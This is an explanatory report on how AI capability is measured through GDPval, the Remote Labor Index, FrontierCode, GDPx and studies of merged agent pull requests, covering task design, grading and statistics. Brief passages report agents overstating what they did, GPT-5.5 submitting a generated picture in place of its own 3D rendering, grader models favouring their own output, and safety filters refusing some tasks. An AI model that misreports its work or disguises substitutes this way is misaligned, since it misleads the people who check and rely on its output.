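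Opus 4.8 scored highest at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If these are plain averages over tasks, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50. Newer models thus seem to meet a maintainer's standard on many tasks, but the overall score depends heavily on how hard the chosen tasks are.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new version of the benchmark with larger changes and more blockers. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Eight models that were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 were spread over 28 points on the new version. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. A fix that misses the other places is partly broken, so ordinary tests miss some functional faults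 as well as problems of style.

Other benchmarks show similar results. Some tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026) involve reorganizing code without changing what it does. Every model would pass these 60% to 80% of the time if only tests counted, but far less often on the reviewers' criteria. The strongest agents on *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can do the work of very senior engineers, pass only about half their attempts. More than half of that benchmark's pass-or-fail criteria concern something other than working code, so an agent can fail by, for example, overstating what it has done or not mentioning a risk.

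None of these benchmarks repeats METR's blind review. They use fixed criteria, some of which an AI model grades, and they lack a comparison like METR's 47 human fixes. They also use tasks chosen to be hard. The results show that recent models still often fail on things that tests leave out, but not how many ordinary fixes a maintainer would now reject.

### Merging in real projects

Records of real pull requests show a much smaller difference between agents and people. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests for making code faster, compared with 65% of people's. A person can discard an agent's bad attempts and improve the good ones before anyone else sees them. But projects merged half of the accepted agent pull requests within about two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review. The median for people's was more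 than two and a half hours.

A merge is weaker evidence of quality than a verdict from METR's maintainers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow code and detected no link between including a test and getting merged. Most of the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026), merged agent proposals had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix compared with human ones from the same projects. If 10% of human proposals needed a later fix, about 15% of agent proposals would. The agent that made the original proposal also wrote about 70% of the later fixes to agent proposals, so much of the repair work did not fall to a person.

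Rejection is also an imperfect measure of code quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests and linked failure to merge with failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also with timing and how a project organizes its work. Some maintainers object to any use of AI. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found reasons for rejection that ranged from code that would not build to "looks AI to me".

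De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, writes that AI fixes to his terminal software went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. He estimates that about 80% of the project's pull requests now involve AI.

Developers may not get more work merged with a better model. From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and most of its users in Claude Code fell back on the older Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that these developers' merge rates barely changed. The evidence is observational and covers less than three weeks. Developers could also have corrected more of the weaker model's code themselves, which merge rates don't measure.

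## GDPval and the comparison of AI deliverables with experts' work

A program can check at least part of what a coding agent produces. Most office work, such as a sales quote, a nursing care plan or a slide deck, has no test script, so somebody has to read and judge it. OpenAI organised such judging on a large scale for GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. GDPval uses blind comparisons between models' and professionals' deliverables.

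### How OpenAI chose the work

The name GDPval refers to gross domestic product (GDP). In *GDPVAL*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, health care and finance. Within each sector, they chose the five mostly digital occupations (four in retail) with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include software developers, lawyers and registered nurses, as well as concierges, recreation workers and supervisors of police detectives.

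People from these occupations wrote the tasks. OpenAI required at least four years of experience, and the writers averaged 14. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the writer's own finished deliverable. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and the writers revised it in response.

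The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from these 220. The professionals estimated that half of the public tasks take five hours or less and that the longest takes 100 hours. These tasks are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified.

### One task from brief to verdict

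OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reproduces a brief for a manufacturing engineer at a factory that builds trucks for spooling cable in underground mines. In the final test, workers reel a big spool of cable onto the truck and off again, twice. One person operates the truck's test unit while another turns the spool. The work is risky and clutters the floor, so the manager wants a jig (a device that holds the spool) that would let one person run the test. An attached file gives the size of the drum and the structure of the deliverable. The engineer has to design the jig in 3D software and hand in a PDF that explains the design with pictures. The brief leaves strength and cost calculations for separate tasks.

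The expert who wrote this task supplied a design with an exploded view of the parts. A model gets the same brief and file, but it has only one attempt and can't ask about anything unclear.

For the paper, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts from the occupation grade each result. A grader reads the brief and the reference files, opens the model's deliverable and the professional's, ranks them and explains the ranking. This takes over an hour on average. The ranking places the model's work as better than the professional's, as good, or worse.

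So each model gets nine verdicts per task. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the verdicts for the jig, but suppose the graders preferred a model's design twice, called it equal once and preferred the engineer's six times. The model would have won or tied three times out of nine, or 33%. Its win-or-tie rate on GDPval is the average of these percentages over all 220 tasks.

The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

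### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* gives 38.8% for GPT-5, and TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 12.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 in summer 2025, so its models' rate tripled in little more than a year. All of these models are now several generations old.

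A model matches the professionals when its wins equal its losses. Because some comparisons end in ties, this happens at a win-or-tie rate slightly above 50%. For example, if two equally good professionals tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

OpenAI's models had passed the task writers on that measure by the following winter. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%, so it lost 29%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%.

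OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the most recent win-or-tie rates. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, GPT-5.4 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is meant for harder work, scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5. If these scores also come from 220 tasks, each has a margin of error of up to about five points, so the order of the top models is unreliable. The announcement does not state who graded the work. Experts probably did, since they are GDPval's standard graders and in 2025 OpenAI considered its automated grader too unreliable to replace them.

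OpenAI did not publish a newer figure of this kind with its next two major launches. *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead reports results for GDPval-AA v2, a version that an AI model grades. The evaluation tables in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) do not include GDPval.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA. As Brand and Burnham described the version of early 2026, the firm gives every model the public tasks in the same scaffold, then has Gemini 3 Pro compare the outputs of two models at a time. The professionals' deliverables play no part. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where only the difference between two players matters. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win with probability

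1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In July, the ratings were 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,600 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. The judge should therefore prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time and Fable 5's to Sol's about 52%. The ratings do not measure how often either model's work would beat a professional's.

There is also no safe way to convert these ratings into win rates against professionals. GPT-5.5 was 531 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA v2. Their win-or-tie rates against professionals in April, 84.9% and 67.3%, would correspond to a gap of about 175 points if ties counted as wins. The two tests use different scaffolds and judges and may differ in other ways, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. AI-graded ratings are useful for ranking new models cheaply, but showing that a model has matched human experts requires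 comparing its work with theirs.

### Why models lost

OpenAI used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of fault. The percentages below are shares of all of each model's deliverables, including those that won.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
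| Required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable file | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Few AI deliverables lost to the experts' work because of a wrong fact. More lost because the model did not follow the instructions. This was particularly common for Gemini and Grok, which often failed to provide promised files or use the data in the reference files.

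The table covers only a minority of GPT-5's losses, however. The faults it lists add up to about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables, but GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. In most of those losses, the graders either gave no clear reason or simply thought the professional had done better work. Which fault ranks first also depends on how the faults are categorized. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. In the later version's table, missing or wrongly delivered material accounts for about 10% of GPT-5's deliverables and formatting for about 6%.

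An employer cares more about how bad the losing work was than which category it falls into. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They rated about 48% acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and about 29% bad or worse. That 29% includes about 3% rated catastrophic, meaning that real use would do harm, for example by insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In the other 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

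Out of every 100 GPT-5 deliverables, then, about 39 won or tied, 14 lost but were preferred by a second expert, 29 were usable but weaker, and 18 were unfit for use, including about two that were dangerous. The 39% win-or-tie rate therefore understates how much of GPT-5's work was usable. But an employer would have to check all 100 deliverables to find the 18 unfit ones, and the two dangerous ones could cost more than all the others save.

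Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. OpenAI attributes Claude's lead to better layout and visual design. The effects of file type and occupation are hard to separate, since the jobs that call for a plain text reply differ from those that call for a spreadsheet or slides. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models were already close to parity with experts in 2025, while in some other sectors every model scored low.

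Some of GPT-5's formatting errors came from weak prompting. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares where a character had failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to turn every page into an image and look at it before submitting. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64%.

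The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. More reasoning also helped, by up to six points. These gains cost almost nothing and came from habits that a competent employee already has, but they are modest next to the rise from 38.8% to 84.9% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### How much time a fast model saves

In its announcement, OpenAI said models were roughly 100 times faster than experts at a hundredth of the cost, but noted that these figures cover only the model's running time and price, not the work of supervising it. In the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues made a more useful estimate by assuming that a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough.

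The model's running time M and the review time R come up every time. If the model succeeds with probability w, the professional also has to spend the full human time H in the remaining 1 − w of cases. So

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes. R is 109 minutes, the average time that graders took when they first graded a task. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, so M is about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate in this calculation is 39%. The expected time is

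4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes out of 404 and works 1.12 times as fast as before. An infinitely fast model with the same win rate would save only another 4.5 minutes, because the professional spends almost all of the time reviewing the model's work and redoing the failures.

Trying a model saves time only if its win rate w is greater than (R + M) / H, because the time saved is w × H − R − M. With these averages, even an instant model needs a win rate above 27%. GPT-4o's was 12.5%, so although it was 327 times as fast as a professional, using it would have taken 464 minutes, an hour longer than the professional working alone.

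The first two rows of this table use the paper's figures. The last two keep GPT-5's speed and the same review time, and change only the win rate.

| Case | Model and review | Redoing failures | Total | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 12.5% | 110 min | 354 min | 464 min | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5, 39% | 114 min | 246 min | 360 min | 1.12 times |
| GPT-5.5's score, 84.9% | 114 min | 61 min | 175 min | 2.3 times |
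| A model that never fails | 114 min | 0 min | 114 min | 3.6 times |

A model that won or tied every comparison would still make a professional only about 3.6 times as fast if someone spent 109 minutes checking each result. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed GPT-6 Astra taking 24 steps per GDPval task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. Taking fewer steps makes a model cheaper to run but hardly shortens the whole job. Quicker review would save far more time, for instance if the professional trusted the model enough to check only parts of the work.

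OpenAI also considered letting the model try again after each failure. With unlimited attempts, the expected time becomes (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. For GPT-4o it becomes 882 minutes, since the professional would on average review eight deliverables to get a good one. The formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model fails some tasks however often it tries, as METR found with GPT-5 on software tasks, and on those the professional would keep reviewing failures forever. OpenAI thinks its estimate is instead too high, because people would improve their prompts after a failure and review the next attempt faster.

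Using averages makes the estimate too favourable because models fail more often on long tasks, which also take longest to redo. For example, if a model has a win rate of 60% on a one-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task, the average win rate is 40% and the average length is 5.5 hours, so the formula gives 3.3 hours of redoing per task. The true figure is 4.2 hours, the average of 0.4 hours for the short task and 8 hours for the long one.

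The paper defines w as the share of comparisons that the model wins, but its 39% figure for GPT-5 is almost exactly the model's combined rate of wins and ties. Counting ties as successes is reasonable, but it can change the result considerably. If GPT-5.2, which tied 21% of the time, were as fast as GPT-5, the professional would work about 1.75 times as fast with ties counted and about 1.3 times as fast without them.

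The effect of the other assumptions is harder to judge. Assuming that every losing deliverable must be redone from scratch is too pessimistic, since experts considered about half of GPT-5's losing work acceptable. But the formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that gets through. The reviewers had a professional's version beside them, which a real user would not have, but a real user would already know the assignment and wouldn't need to study the brief. Most importantly, the result is calculated from separate measurements, and nobody in the study was timed doing a task with a model's help.

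### Complete briefs and single attempts

Before a model receives the jig task, someone has noticed the problem, chosen a jig as the solution, measured the drum and set the strength calculations aside. Most GDPval tasks are similar. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people often have to put effort into working out what the task is.

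OpenAI tested how much the detail in the briefs matters by shortening them to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results.

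GPT-5 unsurprisingly did worse with the shorter briefs, but the cause is less clear than it seems. If a brief no longer mentions that the client wants a two-page PDF, a professional may also hand in something else. The paper describes only GPT-5's attempts at the short briefs, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. In METR's "AR report" experiment, by contrast, a model did better once a misleading hint was removed. Removing information hurts most when the model needs it and cannot recover it, as in GDPval, where the model has nobody to ask.

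GDPval allows only one attempt at each task, so it doesn't test revision after feedback or working out what a client needs. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who revises a brief after hearing from the client, or who talks to the client before deciding that a brief is needed. A model might improve its work a good deal after one round of comments, but a professional would normally get that round too. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a workplace, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people.

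Brand and Burnham also point out that the models receive only the files they need, while an office worker has to find those files among many others. They expect GDPval scores to rise along with the practical usefulness of AI, but mainly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and then checks.

The live web causes further problems. More than half of the tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose web sources had become inaccessible. Around 5% are set at a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come, and a model that can look up what happened has an advantage the original professional did not have. This affects too few tasks to explain scores above 80%, but it will get worse as the benchmark ages.

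### How far the graders agree

OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 for a model's win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. A win and a tie, for example, count as half agreement. Human experts averaged 71% agreement with each other. Two graders who picked verdicts at random in the same proportions would average at least 50%, so the experts agreed only moderately.

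This damages the overall score less than it damages any single verdict, because a model's result comes from 1,980 comparisons, and the quirks of individual graders largely cancel out over that many. Careless or arbitrary verdicts still pull scores toward the middle, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. Preferences that the graders share do not cancel out. If most experts prefer attractive slides, a model that makes them will gain on every task that involves slides. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer and look beyond appearance.

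OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is 21 points above chance, so the grader falls short by about a quarter of that margin. Its agreement with experts was lower when it judged the more capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output. The grader could not grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human experts.

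### What a win or a tie stands for

The professional in each comparison wrote the task and so knew exactly what the brief meant, which should make their deliverable hard to beat. But they may have had little reason to polish a benchmark sample as they would work for a client. OpenAI says some deliverables are existing pieces of work and others are constructed to resemble one. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes they reviewed, although their projects had previously accepted all of them. If some of GDPval's human deliverables would also fail a review, a model could tie with one and still produce something a client would refuse.

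GDPval's graders compare deliverables, whereas a client decides whether to accept the work. A deliverable can win the comparison and still be unacceptable, or lose it and still be acceptable, as the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables show. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring the client's decision, and its top score was about 4% in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro had 74% on GDPval. The two benchmarks also contain very different work, so the difference in scores does not measure how strict their standards are.

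A rate of 84.9% does not mean that a model can do 84.9% of the work in these occupations. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that OpenAI counted in the Labor Department's database, or 14%. For registered nurses and police supervisors, they cover documents but not caring for patients or supervising officers. OpenAI picked the occupations by their economic weight, but each contributes five tasks to the score, so concierges count as much as software developers.

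OpenAI designed this test, chose its graders and sells several of the models being tested. The initial results do not suggest favouritism, since a competitor's model ranked first. OpenAI also ran Claude through Anthropic's own app so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files. A more serious concern is that developers can train their models for a benchmark they value. OpenAI reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The improvement may well carry over to similar office work, but OpenAI gave no results showing how far. The public requests have also been online since September 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, although OpenAI did not publish the professionals' answers with them.

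### GDPx and the choice of occupations

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to GDPval's first step, the choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or from the Labor Department's list. They argue that AI affects the economy very unevenly and that many tasks are already too cheap to justify paying for a top model, so anyone who wants to track the best models should test them where they will matter most.

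Their own benchmark, GDPx, came out in November 2026. It has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist data companies, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Its 11 fields include chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading, law, materials science and research on improving AI itself. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%.

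These low scores are compatible with GDPval's high ones, because GDPx has harder tasks and scores them differently. In law and finance, a partly correct answer normally gets no credit. Some of the low scores also reflect refusals, since safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those fields.

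The better selection depends on the purpose. GDPx suits a buyer or investor who wants to know which model is ahead on the most demanding work, since GDPval no longer separates the leading models well. But someone asking how much of today's paid work AI could take over needs the ordinary occupations that GDPx drops. A property manager's routine letter may not justify the price of the best model, but a cheaper one can probably write it, and there are far more such letters than chip designs. Both benchmarks depend on a guess about where AI will matter. OpenAI based its guess on current wages, which are at least public figures, while SemiAnalysis used its own forecast of where the most capable models will be worth their price.

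## The Remote Labor Index and its first result

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses freelance projects that people had already finished, most of them for a paying client, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, created the RLI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the design and the first results in October 2025. As Scale AI explains, a freelance project comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. It can therefore show whether an agent could replace the freelancer, and not just help with part of the work.

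### From 550 work samples to 240 projects

The freelancing platform Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories. The researchers kept those in which one person can complete a project at a computer and a judge can assess the result immediately. They dropped work that depends on contact with the client, such as customer service, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They excluded search-engine optimization because its effects take time to show, and desktop software because the judges' web-based viewer could not run it. They also left out content writing and related categories, on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. That left 43 categories, or 45 by the count in the paper's appendix.

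They then hired 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours and earned an average of $23,364 on the platform. The freelancers sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. A few dozen of the final projects came from elsewhere, mainly from people who had put their work online and agreed to its use. The researchers checked that each brief was complete, replaced real company names and logos with invented ones, and discarded projects that didn't work as a test. The remaining 240 projects cover 23 categories. Ten projects are public, and the researchers keep the other 230 private so that models can't train on them.

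Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work and $143,991 in fees. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means, 28.9 hours and $633, are much higher because of a few very large projects (the longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500). These means imply roughly $22 an hour. Freelancers reported the figures themselves, and the researchers have no completion time for 16% of the projects. But time and price correlate strongly, which makes it less likely that the freelancers were guessing.

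### The earbuds project

In one public project, a company with a new design of wireless earbuds wants five short marketing animations, delivered as video clips, and 3D models of the earbuds and the case. The animations should show the silicone tips, the charging case, the marks for left and right, and a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery. The brief comes with three images of the earbuds from different views, one of the battery swap and one of the case. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported 60 hours of work.

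An agent gets the same brief and images. Its prompt prohibits questions and lists the file formats the judges can open. In the first round, most agents could also use separate AI models to generate images, speech or video, or could operate a Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard. The agent submits its files once and cannot revise them.

The Washington Post (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made poor 3D models and that Manus, an agent from a Chinese company of the same name, made none. The earbuds in Manus's clips also changed appearance from one clip to the next.

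Each judge reads the brief, looks through the freelancer's files and the agent's, and gives the agent's deliverable one of three ratings, with a written reason.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | It satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's deliverable, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it |
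| 3 | As for 2, and its overall quality is higher than the freelancer's |

Three judges rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. A judge may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. On the earbuds project, the missing 3D model would be enough. No agent passed that project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which an agent's final rating is 2 or 3.

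### How reliable the judging is

The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They therefore switched to holistic grading. Judges must accept small flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's work has the same flaws.

People do all the judging because an AI judge would have to open each file in suitable software and operate that software well, which is still hard for agents. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a trial of such a judge. The researchers had tuned it to match human decisions on earlier agents, but it accepted 17.9% of the deliverables from the newer GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%. A superficial check can go wrong, as one bathroom redesign shows. GPT-5.5 submitted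 an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, and only someone who opens the 3D file will notice the substitution.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the human judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. When almost every deliverable fails, judges will agree nearly all the time even if they can't tell which ones deserve to pass. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree on 95.1% of them (0.975² + 0.025²). So the 94.4% figure shows that judges agreed most of the agents' work was bad, but it hardly tests whether they could agree on the rare good piece. This also makes it misleading to compare the figure with the 71% agreement among GDPval's graders.

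The researchers' own checks are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that judges had accepted, to remove mistaken passes. To look for mistaken failures, two of them graded one agent's work on each of 50 random projects, and they found no such failures. That result rules out a mistaken-failure rate above about 5.8%, with 95% confidence. But if 5% of deliverables had wrongly failed, the best agent's true success rate could have been around 7.5%, three times the published rate. There is no sign that this happened, and the usual faults were obvious, but 50 projects is a small sample for measuring a rate so close to zero.

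### The Elo score

The automation rate counts an almost acceptable animation the same as an empty folder, so a rate near zero can hide real differences between agents. The researchers therefore also had judges compare two agents' deliverables on the same project. Judges chose which deliverable was closer to what a client would accept and which had higher overall quality. The researchers used the quality judgment if both agents had completed the project, and the closeness judgment otherwise.

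They used these choices to calculate Elo ratings like those in GDPval-AA, fixing the freelancers' rating at 1,000. The agents' ratings ran from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus. This 98-point lead means judges should prefer Manus's work to Gemini's in about 64% of comparisons, a modest but real advantage that they could not have established from the automation rate.

Judges agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, well above the 33% expected by chance, and gave directly opposite answers only 5.9% of the time. The ratings are less useful for measuring how far agents are from human work. Manus is rated 491 points below the freelancers, which implies it should beat them 5.6% of the time, more than double the rate the judges found. A single scale has to fit all the comparisons, and it evidently fits the ones against freelancers badly.

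Mazeika and colleagues also interpret the ratings as steady progress from older to newer models. The six systems in the first round don't show this clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the newest but ranked fourth, while Manus ranked first with deliverables it had mostly produced in June.

### The scores of October 2025

The table gives the first results for six systems, all now obsolete. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported a best score of 15.8%. The rates, ratings and fees in the table come from the paper, and the project counts and intervals are calculated from the rates.

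| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval | Elo | Fees earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 0.9% to 4.8% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 0.9% to 4.8% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 0.6% to 4.2% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 0.2% to 3.0% | 411 | $210 |

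The counts assume that all 240 projects contribute to the score. According to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the 230 private ones do, but its scores (2.50%, 2.08%, 1.67% and so on) match whole numbers of projects out of 240. Using 230 instead would barely change the intervals.

The leaderboard gives no margin of error, so it has to be worked out. The textbook formula fails for such small counts, and would put the lower limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured rate p on n projects it is

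(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Manus, p is 0.025 and n is 240, which gives (0.0330 ± 0.0213) / 1.016, or 1.2% to 5.3%. If the researchers had happened to collect a different 240 projects of the same kind, Manus could easily have scored 1.5% or 5%. This allows only for luck in the choice of projects. Mistakes by the judges and variation between one run and the next would widen the interval further.

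All six intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't prove the systems are equally good, particularly since they attempted the same projects, so a direct comparison is better. Manus, in first place, passed four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last. The evidence of a difference would be strongest if Manus passed both of Gemini's projects plus four that Gemini failed. Even then, if the two were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to go to either system, and the chance of all four going to the same one would be one in eight. That is above the usual threshold of one in 20, so the difference in automation rates isn't statistically significant even between first and last place. Every system did fail the great majority of the projects.

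Manus did even worse in money terms, earning 1.2% of the available fees because few of the six projects it passed were expensive. The paper's other money measure, "autoflation", is how much less the whole set of projects would cost if a buyer used an agent wherever one could do acceptable work for less than the freelancer. The six systems together earned $5,768, so autoflation could not have exceeded about 4% even if no two systems had passed the same project. The measure assumes that the buyer knows in advance, at no cost, which agent will succeed.

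Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation, and that AI's immediate effect would be to assist workers. The index can't support either forecast, because a score from a single date doesn't show how fast scores will rise, and nobody in the study worked with an agent's help. Mazeika was more careful in Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025), saying that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years.

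### Why projects failed and which ones passed

The researchers sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four types of fault. A deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
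| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Some of these faults look easy to fix. An agent that opened its files before submitting them would catch an empty one, as GPT-5 caught its broken PDFs on GDPval once it was prompted to look. Poor quality, the most common fault, is harder to fix because the agent first has to recognize it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or trying it out. METR's contractors had seen the same weakness in software tasks that had no test to run.

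Other agents produced polished work that ignored the brief. A jewellery client wanted a new version of a ring with the diamond cut differently. One agent ignored the supplied picture and generated two images of new rings that didn't match each other. The Washington Post found that the best AI version of a web game was playable but lacked the brewing theme the client requested. An agent also turned a hand-drawn floor plan into a digital one that looked plausible but was completely wrong.

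Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, attributed many failures to weak visual understanding and to the lack of long-term memory, which keeps agents from learning from feedback over days or weeks. Weak visual understanding fits the examples well. The lack of memory is unlikely to have mattered much here, because each agent attempted each project only once and got no feedback.

The projects that passed were mostly audio and image work, with some report writing, data collection and code for interactive charts. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus passed a project for two Halloween-themed Facebook ads, where an image model can do most of the work in one step. The ads had to combine the client's photos of food with a slogan, a 20% discount and a coupon code.

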